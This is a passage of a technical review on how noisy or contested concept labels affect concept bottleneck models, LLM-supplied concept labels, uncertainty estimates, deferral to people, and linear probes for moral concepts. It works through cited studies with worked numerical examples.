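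The clean model's 99.8% is less impressive than it looks. Park and colleagues prepared CUB as Koh and colleagues had, so the "correct" values are the voted ones, and entering all 112 amounts to telling the label head the species. A birdwatcher who entered what the photograph showed would differ from the voted values on about 20 concepts, if they agreed with them as often as CUB's workers did.

One of the two remedies, sharpness-aware minimisation, changes how the network is trained. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the adjustment that would reduce the loss fastest from there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, which tend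 to depend less on a few bad labels. With 20% noise, the method raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% and accuracy on susceptible concepts from 66.5% to 70.3%.

The other remedy is to have people correct the concepts the model is least sure of, those with scores closest to 0.5. With 20% noise, correcting five randomly chosen concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain ones raised it to 71.2%. Combining both remedies and correcting ten concepts gave 85.1%. With 40% noise, the same combination gave only 12.4%. The method also assumes that each correction has a right answer, but a contested concept may not have one.

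### A loss that trusts labels less

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the labels and changes the concept loss. Cross-entropy pushes the model towards every label as if it were correct. The new loss assumes only that the dataset's label is better than a guess drawn from the model's own prediction. If the model gives "red wing" a score of 0.9, the guess is "yes" nine times in ten. If the guess matches the dataset's label, that label has no effect on the model; otherwise, the model adjusts as it would under cross-entropy.

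Let π be the probability the model gives to the dataset's label. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit has magnitude 1 − π. The gradient of the preference-based loss is the same when the draw differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − π, and is zero otherwise. Its average magnitude is therefore (1 − π)².

| Probability the model gives to the dataset's label | Push under cross-entropy | Average push under the preference-based loss |
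|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A wrong label therefore always adjusts the model less than it would under cross-entropy. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that noise also shifts the average adjustment less, relative to clean labels, than it does under cross-entropy.

However, the proof concerns the absolute size of the adjustments that labels make to the model, and the loss shrinks the adjustments from correct labels too. Once a model is 90% confident of the right answer, a wrong label adjusts it 81 times as strongly as a correct one, compared with 9 times under cross-entropy. The benefit may come mainly early in training, before the model is confident of anything. Penaloza and colleagues measured the adjustments during training and found the clearest difference early on.

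The experiments support the method better than the proof does. In them, 10% to 40% of the concept labels in CUB, AwA2 and a collection of celebrity faces were flipped, while the output labels were left correct. Ordinary bottlenecks lost less accuracy when trained with the preference-based loss than with cross-entropy, and interventions still worked well until 40% of the labels were flipped. With no added noise, the preference-based loss raised species accuracy on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%, but it made concept predictions on the faces slightly worse.

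It also changes what a score means when people disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators would call a certain kind of comment an insult, and the training data contains many such comments with one annotator's label each. Cross-entropy settles at 0.8. Under the preference-based loss, the opposing pushes balance at the score q where

0.8 × (1 − q)² = 0.2 × q²

which gives q = 2/3. A 60-to-40 split gives about 0.55. The loss pulls scores towards 0.5, which fits Penaloza and colleagues' observation that their models report more uncertainty. A moderator who read 0.67 as the share of people who see an insult would underestimate it.

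### Random flips and real disagreement

Both teams name subjective labelling as a source of bad concept labels, but their main experiments spread errors evenly over all the items, whereas disagreement is concentrated on some of them. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, nobody considers 800 insulting, everybody considers 100 insulting, and 60% of people consider the other 100 insulting.

| Comments | Number | Labels changed by 10% random flips | Labels against the larger group, with panels of three |
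|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees an insult | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Everybody sees an insult | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| People split 60 to 40 | 100 | 10 | about 35 |

Random flips label 80 harmless comments as insults, which no annotator would do, whereas the panels' reversals here all fall on contested comments. This difference matters most for rare concepts such as purity, which a majority of annotators found in 2% of comments in the Reddit corpus. If a tenth of all purity labels were flipped at random, only about one in six of the resulting positive labels would be correct. Real annotators disagree about purity, but they seldom see it in comments where nobody else could.

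Random flips are also easier to undo than the effect of disagreement. If a share s of people would apply a concept to a comment, and each label flips with probability r, the average label is r + (1 − 2r) × s. With r at 0.1, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.74 and 0.26. The comments keep their order, and a developer who knows r can recover the original shares. No single formula does this for disagreement, because its effect differs from comment to comment.

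A very large panel would label all 100 contested comments as insults. If those comments had something in common, such as teasing between friends, a network could easily learn to label them that way. It would predict the labels accurately, and no measure of concept accuracy would show that 40% of people reject a tenth of those labels. Park and colleagues could measure the damage in their experiment because they had kept the correct labels from before the flips, but no such set exists when opinion is divided.

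In some experiments, Penaloza and colleagues came closer to real disagreement by using the certainty ratings in CUB. They flipped 10% of the labels that workers were most certain of and 40% of those workers were least certain of. This concentrated errors on doubtful cases, though the flips were still random. The table shows the results for ordinary bottlenecks. AUC is the chance that a photograph with a concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

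| Labels and loss | Species accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise, cross-entropy | 75.3% | 0.937 |
| No added noise, preference-based | 80.0% | 0.952 |
| Flips by certainty, cross-entropy | 73.3% | 0.876 |
| Flips by certainty, preference-based | 79.3% | 0.913 |
| 40% flips within groups, cross-entropy | 68.2% | 0.652 |
| 40% flips within groups, preference-based | 78.0% | 0.695 |

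The groups in the last two rows are sets of related attributes, such as wing colours, not groups of people. A flip within a group might turn "red wing" into "brown wing". Park and colleagues ran a similar test and found that, at high noise levels, flips within groups reduced concept accuracy slightly more than independent flips did. Neither team tested labels that differ because annotators belong to different groups or hold different values.

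The sizes of the losses therefore don't transfer to subjective concepts. The fall to 4.0% species accuracy depends on errors that real annotators would not make, and it came from a task that involves choosing among 200 species. There is also no reason to expect the same concepts to be fragile. A common concept that people dispute could be affected more by disagreement than a rare one they agree on.

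The finding about interventions is more likely to hold, because a label head fits its rule to the labels it receives, whether those labels are wrong by chance or reflect one group's standards.

Output accuracy should also be a poor guide to concept quality here, because concept quality fell much more than accuracy under several kinds of label. With 40% flips within groups, the preference-based model lost only two points of species accuracy, while its concept AUC lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The voted labels in CUB had a similar effect without any artificial noise. An accurate toxicity model could therefore have an "insult" score that few people would recognise as measuring insults. The preference-based loss cannot fix this if the single label misrepresents people's views, because it still trains the model to rank that label above every alternative.

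### Concept labels from a language model

A developer can ask a language model for concept labels instead of paying annotators. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues did this for hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate) in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025). Their concepts are adjectives, such as "derogatory" and "prejudiced", which social scientists helped to choose. For each text and adjective, they asked a Llama model whether the adjective described the text and told it to answer as an expert, such as a psychologist or social scientist.

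The concept score is the probability that the model's answer begins with "yes", added up over variants such as "Yes" and "YES". Calculating this probability directly, instead of sampling answers, gives the same text the same score every time. A small network then learns how much each adjective should count and predicts the label. With Llama 3.1, the bottleneck averaged a macro-F1 score of 0.685 on five datasets, compared with 0.713 for a fine-tuned language model with no readable concepts.

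The classifier still learns its final labels from people, which can hide a mismatch between the model's concepts and readers' concepts. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on a set of Reddit comments labelled as hate, counter speech or neutral. It scored 0.270 when asked for the label directly, below the 0.347 for random guessing. The bottleneck built on the same model's adjective scores reached 0.581. The adjective scores evidently contained useful information, and the classifier learned how to use it from human labels. But the classifier would work equally well if the model consistently applied "derogatory" in a different sense than readers do.

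Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which CUB attributes each bird species has and trained a bottleneck on the answers. They report that these labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet the bottleneck identified the right species 68.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so the 21.8% probably measures something narrower, such as overlap among the attributes marked as present. To tell species apart, a model needs concept labels that differ consistently between species, whether or not people would accept those labels.

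### Whose view the model's label carries

A language model's answer about an adjective depends on the model and the prompt, and does not come from a majority vote among annotators. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 raised the bottleneck's macro-F1 score on German tweets from 0.746 to 0.781, so the two models must have scored at least some adjectives differently. A developer who updates the language model may therefore change what the concept "derogatory" means without changing its name.

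A score of 0.6 from a language model may not mean that about 60% of people would say yes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well language models predict the share of annotators who would say yes. They used Gab posts labelled for hate speech, texts labelled for emotions, and ratings of chatbot answers. The models received the annotators' guidelines and a prompt to consider possible disagreement. They either estimated the share directly or gave the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers then took the share of "yes" answers as the estimate.

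Asking for an estimate worked better in 98.3% of comparisons on items the annotators disagreed about. Ni and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the probabilities of a model's output words were poor estimates of opinion. The adjective scores are probabilities of this kind, so a developer should not read them as vote shares without checking them against people's answers.

Training language models to reason did not make them better at predicting how annotators split. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that have one checkable answer, such as mathematics. On items that divided annotators, the reasoning versions were closer to the share of annotators who chose each label in only 18% of comparisons. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step before answering did help, improving the match in 70% of comparisons.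 The harm may therefore come more from training a model to find a single right answer than from reasoning itself.

Larger models predicted the majority's label better than smaller ones in 86.7% of comparisons, but they were better at predicting the share of annotators who chose each label on divided items in only 56.7%. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, so its exact results may not hold for current ones. It still shows that a model can get better at predicting the majority's label without getting better at predicting how many people disagree.

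Developers can't substitute agreement between language models for agreement between people. In Berlin and Swanda's study, people disagreed about non-violent crime far more often than the models did. Training models on human votes, as Lu and colleagues did for offensive posts, can help them learn vote shares more accurately, but it still requires collecting several people's answers.

Prompting the model to answer in a role, such as that of a social scientist, may change the scores, but only a comparison with social scientists' own answers could establish that the scores match their views. For a contested adjective such as "degrading", a developer would also need answers from members of the group that a post is about. Otherwise, the display would show one model's score with no indication of which readers would agree with it.

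## What training on uncertainty and disagreement does to a bottleneck

Yes-or-no concept labels contain no values such as 0.6, but a person correcting the scores of a bottleneck trained on them may want to enter one. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic study of how concept-based models handle such corrections. They let people intervene with probabilities, and they compared models trained on hard concept labels (0 or 1) with models trained on soft ones.

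### Unsure people

Their first dataset, UMNIST, simulates doubt. Each item has ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one. The concepts are the identities of the digits, and the output is the number of ones. A setting δ controls the doubt. The concept label for a one is a random number between 1 − δ and 1, and the label for a zero is one between 0 and δ. The researchers also blend each digit with a picture of the opposite digit in the same proportion.

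Interventions helped hard-trained models much less when the values were uncertain, even at low levels of doubt. For concept embedding models, the benefit dropped particularly sharply at δ = 0.6. Some of that drop probably comes from error, because values can fall on the wrong side of 0.5 once δ exceeds 0.5. At δ = 0.6, one value in six does, so about 84% of the ten-digit items contain at least one misleading value.

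Training on soft labels made the models more robust, even when the level of uncertainty differed between training and intervention, but too much uncertainty in training made them worse. When ordinary bottlenecks learned only half of the concepts, interventions lowered their accuracy, and uncertain interventions lowered it further. Any list of concepts for toxicity will probably be incomplete too.

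Collins and colleagues then studied the bird photographs in CUB, where workers had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These ratings have to be converted to numbers before a model can use them, and the number chosen for "probably" sometimes changed the accuracy dramatically. A single rating also doesn't show what the worker was unsure about. Someone may be certain that a beak is not rounded but unsure whether it is "dagger" or "pointed".

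To avoid this guesswork, the researchers collected new labels, called CUB-S. Each of 89 people described two photographs using all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each group, participants selected the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 answers.

These answers were hard for the models to use. Soft training recovered some of the lost accuracy, but some people's answers still turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. People tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones. They often entered 0, 50 or 100. Because 50 was the default setting, it could mean either that the person was in real doubt or that they hadn't moved the bar.

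Collins and colleagues judged the answers against labels averaged over each species, which they acknowledge are not definitive. Someone who truthfully reported that a tail was hidden could therefore count as badly calibrated. Interventions also worked markedly better with averaged labels than with one worker's answers, probably in part because the averaged labels reveal the species.

None of this measures disagreement between people. Readers who disagree about whether a comment is an insult may all be certain of their answers, while people looking at a bird whose tail is hidden may all report the same doubt. A moderator asked for the probability that a comment is an insult could also report either their own confidence or the share of other people they think would say yes.

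### Uncertainty without annotators

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates its uncertainty about each concept. The network represents each concept in a photograph as a cloud of possible points. The concept's probability depends on whether the cloud lies closer to a learned point for "present" or one for "absent", and the cloud's size measures the uncertainty. Covering part of a bird usually made the clouds larger, and predictions with larger clouds were less accurate.

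The model learned from one list of labels per species, so its uncertainty reflects what is visible in the photograph, not disagreement between annotators. An intervention replaces the concept's distribution with a single point for "present" or "absent", which sets the uncertainty to zero. That makes sense when a birdwatcher has seen the tail. If a moderator did the same for "insult", the model's uncertainty would be zero even though readers still disagreed about the comment.

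### A separate output for disagreement

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) trained part of a bottleneck on annotators' disagreement. Their model, CREDENCE, estimates two kinds of uncertainty for each concept. More training data could remove epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about an unfamiliar phrase, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the text itself.

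CREDENCE starts with a pretrained language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Five small concept heads each predict every concept from those numbers. The heads differ in size and in some training settings, so they make different mistakes. Suppose they score a comment for "insult" as follows:

0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70

The mean is 0.60. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.005, and CREDENCE uses it to measure epistemic uncertainty. The lowest and highest scores form a probability interval from 0.50 to 0.70.

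A linear label head then computes the output from the mean scores. If it multiplies the insult score by 3 and subtracts 1.5, the result is 0.3, which the logistic function converts to a 57% probability that the comment is toxic. Applying the label head to the two ends of the interval gives a range from 50% to 65%. For a concept with a negative weight, the high end of the interval gives the low end of the output. The predicted label depends on the mean, and the range is meant for decisions such as whether to act on the prediction.

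A separate head estimates aleatoric uncertainty. It receives the same numbers from the language model but learns to predict whether annotators disagreed about the concept. For the comment above, it might return 0.9.

Unlike a model trained with the soft-label loss, each concept head still learns from one label per concept and not from the disagreement, so the insult score keeps the meaning that label gave it. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the disagreement head, accuracy on restaurant reviews hardly changed (71.8% without it, 71.6% with it). In this design, training on disagreement adds a warning next to the concept score but leaves the bottleneck much as it was.

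The interval shows how much the five heads' predictions differ, but a moderator could easily mistake this for how much annotators disagree. If all five heads returned 0.60, the interval would shrink to a single point even if annotators had split 60 to 40. More training data could also narrow the interval while annotators disagreed just as much.

### How well it predicts disagreement

Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on restaurant reviews and on two datasets discussed earlier, HateXplain and GoEmotions. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted disagreement and their measure of annotators' disagreement. The first column shows the best version of CREDENCE for each dataset.

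| Dataset | CREDENCE | Best baseline | CREDENCE without the disagreement head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.785 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| HateXplain | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| GoEmotions | 0.198 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

The last two columns are identical to three decimal places. They should be similar, because the best baseline (an ensemble of five bottlenecks) and CREDENCE without its disagreement head both rely on differences between their predictors. But an exact match on three datasets suggests that the same measurements appear twice, so the last column is weak independent evidence that the separate head is necessary.

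The comparison with the baselines also gives CREDENCE an advantage, because only CREDENCE learned from labels that recorded disagreement. A version of CREDENCE that inferred ambiguity from its own prediction errors reached 0.523 on the reviews, so the extra labels account for much of the rise to 0.785. A better test of the design would train an ordinary classifier on the same labels. Homayounirad and colleagues took a similar approach when they predicted disagreement about values directly.

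The variance between the concept heads correlated modestly with the model's own errors, with coefficients of at most 0.302 on the reviews, 0.289 on HateXplain and 0.103 on GoEmotions.

### "Unknown" is not a dispute

The restaurant result depends on an unusual definition of disagreement. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), five crowd workers labeled each review's view of the food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the text expresses no view on that aspect. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their disagreement head's output with the share of workers who chose "unknown".

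That share can be high when everyone agrees and low when people differ. The second row below is a real example from Abraham and colleagues' dataset, in which workers judged the food in a review that began "The food was average". The other rows are invented.

| Five workers' labels | Share of "unknown" | Pairs of workers who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| five unknown | 100% | 0% |
| three negative, one positive, one unknown | 20% | 70% |
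| three positive, two negative | 0% | 60% |
| three unknown, two positive | 60% | 60% |

A model could therefore score well on this test by detecting whether a review mentions the noise. The results fit this explanation. CREDENCE's correlation was lowest for food (0.72), where 25% of the labels were "unknown", and highest for noise (0.83), where about 76% were. Yet only 78 of 9,541 texts had no majority label for noise, while 5,883 had a majority for "unknown". The count of 78 understates the disagreement because it leaves out three-to-two splits, but many of the "unknown" majorities were probably unanimous or nearly so.

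The texts that CREDENCE flagged as ambiguous were also short, averaging 4.2 words compared with 12.1 for the others. One was "Been there many times", which doesn't mention the food or the service, so even two people with opposite standards for good service are unlikely to disagree about it.

HateXplain and GoEmotions have labels closer to moral and offensive concepts than the reviews do, and CREDENCE did much worse on them. Judging roughly by the squared correlations, its predictions account for about 62% of the variation in ranks on the reviews, 21% on HateXplain and 4% on GoEmotions. Small panels may explain part of the drop, since a few votes measure disagreement poorly. It may also be harder to predict from a text whether people will disagree about an emotion than about whether a review mentions noise.

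### Correcting the contested concepts

Mukherjee and colleagues also used the two kinds of uncertainty to decide which concepts to correct. On the restaurant reviews, correcting the concepts with the highest predicted disagreement raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for correcting those with the highest variance between the concept heads. They conclude that people with a limited budget should correct the most contested concepts first.

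Their description of the experiment leaves some doubt about these figures. They say they replaced the top five concepts, but the reviews have only four, and replacing all four would give the same result in any order. The result for the reviews also comes from a single run. They list random selection as a third strategy but leave it out of their results tables, so we cannot tell how much selecting concepts by either kind of uncertainty improves on selecting them at random.

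On SST-2, a second dataset made up of sentences from film reviews, correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy by 19.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the other strategy. But a language model had supplied the concept labels for SST-2, and there were no records of human disagreement to train the separate head on. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require training on human disagreement.

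Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the gains arise because annotators disagree most about the concepts that most influence the output. Abraham and colleagues collected data that suggest the opposite. They had workers rewrite reviews to change one aspect from negative to positive, and other workers then rated the rewritten reviews from one to five stars.

| Aspect | Share of "unknown" labels | Average rise in stars |
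|---|---|---|
| Food | 25.0% | 1.84 |
| Service | 45.2% | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 63.0% | 0.93 |
| Noise | 75.8% | 0.72 |

The aspects with the most "unknown" labels had the least influence on the rating. These are averages, so an ambiguous aspect could still be decisive in a particular review. But a simpler explanation is that the model gives misleading scores to aspects that a review does not mention, and the corrections remove those scores.

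Whatever the cause, the accuracy gain presupposes that each concept has a correct value. This is a reasonable assumption for Abraham and colleagues' reviews. They also put every group of related reviews that contained a text without a majority label into the training set, so the standard test set had no such texts. An experiment on contested insults would have less reason to treat one answer as the correction and the other as the error.

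### Two sincere corrections

Suppose the "zinger" comment has an insult score of 0.6 because 60% of people would call it an insult. As above, the label head computes three times the insult score, minus 1.5. Ana considers the comment an insult and sets the score to 1, while Ben considers it friendly teasing and sets it to 0.

| Insult score | Total | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, from the model | 0.3 | 57% |
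| 1, from Ana | 1.5 | 82% |
| 0, from Ben | −1.5 | 18% |

If the platform removes comments above 50%, Ana's intervention confirms the removal and Ben's reverses it. Both answered honestly, but 0.6 was already the right estimate of the share of people who see an insult, so both interventions made it less accurate.

Making the output depend more on the concept scores can widen the gap between Ana's result and Ben's. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports experiments in which correct interventions helped more, and incorrect ones did more harm, when this dependence was stronger. Researchers usually want the dependence because it means the model uses its concepts. But if the label head above doubled its weight and computed 6c − 3, where c is the insult score, Ana's value would give 95% and Ben's 5%.

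One person's answer can also change the model's predictions for other concepts. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, an intervention on one concept changes all the concepts correlated with it. A birdwatcher who corrects a wing colour therefore has fewer related concepts to correct by hand. In a toxicity model, Ben's answer about "insult" might also lower the score for "demeaning", even if he finds the comment demeaning in a friendly way.

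Leaving the score at 0.6 can also misrepresent people's answers if the label head reacts only to high scores. With the original label head, the model's output of 57% is close to the average of the outputs that everyone's own answers would produce, which is 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 18%, or about 56%. A stricter label head that computes 10c − 8 would turn a score of 0.6 into 12%. Using each person's own answer, it would give 88% for people who see an insult and almost 0% for the others, for an average of 53%.

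People also intervene for reasons other than correcting errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts split their interventions almost evenly between fixing errors and adjusting features, while lay people working with accurate models mostly adjusted features. Someone who sets "insult" to 0 to see what the model would do makes no claim about the comment, so whose answer is right matters only when the changed score leads to a decision.

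### Show both, name the view, or ask a person

A display could show both results, 82% if the comment is an insult and 18% if it is not, and that 60% of annotators say it is. The moderator could then see that the decision depends on a disputed judgment. This works well for one or two concepts, but five disputed yes-or-no concepts produce 32 combinations. CREDENCE's arithmetic could reduce them to a single range if each disputed concept ran from 0 to 1 instead of covering only the differences between the model's heads. Some points in that range might then come from combinations of concept values that no person would choose.

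Even if it shows both results, an automatic system has to use one value to decide whether to remove the comment. Its developers can at least name the view that the value represents, such as "most annotators", "annotators from the group the comment targets" or "the moderator on duty", so that a user who objects knows what to challenge. Naming the view requires records of who gave each answer and, for predictions about new comments, models of groups or annotator-specific heads. It also makes the developers responsible for a choice that a label such as "corrected value" would hide.

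The third option is to refer the case to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend this for texts on which the concept heads agree but the disagreement head predicts a dispute. The model matched the reference label for 85.7% of these texts, compared with 78.8% of those it would handle automatically. They accept that these texts need a reviewer because people may legitimately differ, not because the model is likely to be wrong. But one reviewer has only one view, so decisions on similar disputed comments would depend on who reviewed them.

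A model that learns when to defer to a person could also learn not to defer contested cases. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) built bottlenecks that can defer either a concept or the final output to a fallible person. In their basic formulation, a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, whether the model or the person gives it, and asking the person adds a penalty λ. Both the model's and the person's answers are compared with a single correct label.

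Suppose that label is the majority's "insult", the model predicts it with 90% accuracy, and 60% of people agree with it. The expected costs are:

model answers: 0.1

person answers: λ + 0.4

The model labels the comment itself instead of referring it to a person, because the training treats the 40% of annotators who disagree as unreliable experts. It would refer a comment if its own prediction was uncertain but the annotators all agreed. Pugnana and colleagues tested tasks such as identifying birds, with simulated experts who were right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Referring cases this way is sensible for those tasks, but it sends the wrong cases to people when they disagree about whether a comment is an insult.

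Referring comments to a reviewer therefore requires a separate estimate of disagreement and a rule about who decides. A platform could show the reviewer both results, ask them to apply a written definition, and record the decision as that reviewer's application of the definition. The reviewer's 0 or 1 would then determine what happens to the comment, and the 60-to-40 split would stay in the data for the next round of training.

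## What disagreement does to probes and concept directions

When a researcher trains a probe for "insult", disputed labels affect only which direction the probe finds in the network's activations. They cannot damage the network as they can damage a bottleneck model, because probing leaves the network unchanged. If annotators use "insult" in two ways, the network may encode both, and the rule for combining their labels determines whether the probe finds one meaning or a mixture.

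### Two groups and two directions

In the invented example below, the activations for a large set of comments follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with equal variance in every direction. Sixty percent of annotators label a comment an insult if its activations point towards direction A, which might track hostile wording. The other 40% label it an insult if its activations point towards a perpendicular direction B, which might track mockery.

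With labels of +1 and −1, a linear probe finds the direction

v = average of (label × activations)

Logistic regression and the difference between the two classes' average activations both point this way when activations are evenly spread. For the first group's labels alone, the average works out at about 0.8 A, and for the second group's at 0.8 B. For combined labels it is

v = 0.8 × (p A + (1 − p) B)

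where p is the weight that the combined labels give to the first group's answer when the groups disagree. Soft labels have p = 0.6, so the direction lies arctan(0.4 / 0.6) = 33.7 degrees from A. Panels of three side with the larger group 64.8% of the time, as in the earlier voting example, so their direction lies arctan(0.352 / 0.648) = 28.5 degrees from A. A very large panel always sides with the larger group and gives A itself.

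A probe θ degrees from a group's own direction matches that group's labels on a fraction 1 − θ/180 of the comments.

| Labels | Angle from A | Matches the 60% group | Matches the 40% group | Matches all individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large majority vote | 0° | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 28.5° | 84% | 66% | 77% |
| Soft labels | 33.7° | 81% | 69% | 76% |
| A separate probe for each group | 0° (A) and 90° (B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

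Of the three pooled probes, the first reproduces the majority label for every comment and matches the most individual labels, but it does no better than chance for 40% of annotators. The soft-label probe fits the minority's labels better, but its direction mixes hostile wording with mockery in a way that neither group does. Only separate probes recover both A and B.

The disagreement in this example is not extreme. Two annotators chosen at random would agree on 76% of comments and have a kappa of 0.52, which is slightly higher than most published scores for moral and offensive labels.

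If B is the exact opposite of A, soft labels give 0.6 A − 0.4 A = 0.2 A, which points the same way as A but is a fifth as long. The minority's labels affect only the length, so the probe gets all of them wrong. Researchers often scale directions to a standard length, which removes the only remaining sign of disagreement. Complete reversal is unlikely for "insult", but Higashi found reversed preferences in almost one in ten raters of artworks.

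Randomly flipping each label with probability r also shortens the direction, multiplying its length by (1 − 2r) without changing where it points. When r is 0.4, the result is again 0.2 A. An opposed minority of 40% and a 40% rate of random flips therefore produce the same direction and the same pattern of votes on each comment. Distinguishing the two cases requires the individual annotators' records, as it did for the two comments that shared a soft label of 0.6.

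When the groups' directions are perpendicular, disagreement rotates the learned direction, and collecting more comments does not correct this. Experiments that flip labels at random, such as those on concept bottleneck models, cannot detect this effect.

Some disagreement doesn't change the direction. If all annotators look for hostile wording but some require more of it, pooling their labels still gives A, the direction for hostile wording, with a threshold between those of the strict and lenient annotators.

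Real groups would probably have overlapping ideas of an insult, so the direction would turn less. If A and B were 60 degrees apart, soft labels would give a direction 23 degrees from A. Real activations also aren't evenly spread, so these angles illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect.

### Where moral probes get their labels

Two studies from 2026 looked for moral concepts inside language models, and neither built its directions from the labels of people who disagreed.

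In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of the five moral foundations in 14 models. They used GPT-5 mini to expand a published set of one-sentence scenarios to about 200 per foundation. In one care scenario, a teenager laughs at someone struggling with their groceries. The care direction is the average activation for care scenarios minus the average for a comparison set, such as scenarios that break only social norms.

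Each generated scenario took its label from the prompt that produced it, and experts then checked the label. In a separate survey, 39 people rated how wrong the scenarios were from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues used the average ratings (3.31 for generated scenarios, 3.45 for originals) to show that the two sets were similar. They did not use the differences between raters.

They then tested the directions on posts from Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus that had a single label and high-confidence annotations. This filter probably removed many contested posts, though it may be weaker than it sounds. The paper reports 61,200 posts, whereas Trager and colleagues describe 16,123 comments with three to five annotators each. If the larger figure counts every annotator's answer, "high confidence" could mean that one annotator felt sure, not that several agreed.

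In the seven models without instruction training, the scores of moral posts and social-norm baseline items differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where the gap was largest. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a moral post would score higher than a baseline item 55% to 69% of the time (chance is 50%), which is modest given that the posts were chosen to be clear.

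The study has stronger evidence that models use these directions. Yu and colleagues added each direction to a model's activations and measured how its answers to a moral questionnaire changed. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. But the scenarios and the questionnaire come from the same psychological theory, and an experiment with one direction per foundation cannot show whether the model also encodes a rival understanding of care. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may reflect cultural and annotator biases.

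In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on small OLMo models for six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, from handwritten examples. Automatic checks and a language-model judge then filtered the pairs. No panel of annotators labelled them, so there was no annotator disagreement to keep or discard.

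Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer. Each had 32 pairs for training and 8 for testing, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The task was also easy, because a probe for fairness had to tell sentences about cheating from neutral ones on the same topic, which requires no position on cases where people disagree about what is fair. The accuracy measures how well the activations separate clear examples, as one language model interpreted them.

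Reblitz-Richardson then recomputed the directions from the original, human-tested scenarios, of which there were only five per foundation. These were selected because the largest share of respondents had assigned them to the intended foundation, so this selection also favoured agreement.

Researchers usually compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. When the two datasets' directions for the same foundation were compared, the cosines ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Directions for different foundations within each dataset, such as care and loyalty, were more alike on average, with mean cosines of 0.41 and 0.62 at a nearby layer.

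Reblitz-Richardson regards the positive cosines as evidence that the directions reflect the model and not just the dataset. They do suggest that the directions have something in common, and the comparison exaggerates the gap between cosines within a dataset and cosines between datasets. Five scenarios give a noisy estimate, which lowers the cosines between datasets, and using the same neutral sentences for every foundation raises those within a dataset. Even so, two directions with a cosine of 0.21 share only about 4% of their squared length, so a model's "care direction" is far from fixed.

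### Same concept, different examples

Concept directions can differ widely even when people seldom disagree about the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained probes for 32 everyday concepts in the same image network, using two collections of labelled photographs separately. The probes worked well, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock" it was slightly negative, although people seldom disagree about whether a photograph shows a rock. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because of differences between the collections, such as how common a concept is. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the photographs in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

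The fitting method can change the direction too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied whether a language model obeys its user or its system instructions when the two conflict. Three standard methods, given the same labels, produced probes with peak accuracies of 81%, 92% and 97%. The average cosines between each pair of directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. With evenly spread activations, all three methods would have found the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives one reason the methods can differ in practice. A difference of averages uses only the centre of each class, while logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the individual examples.

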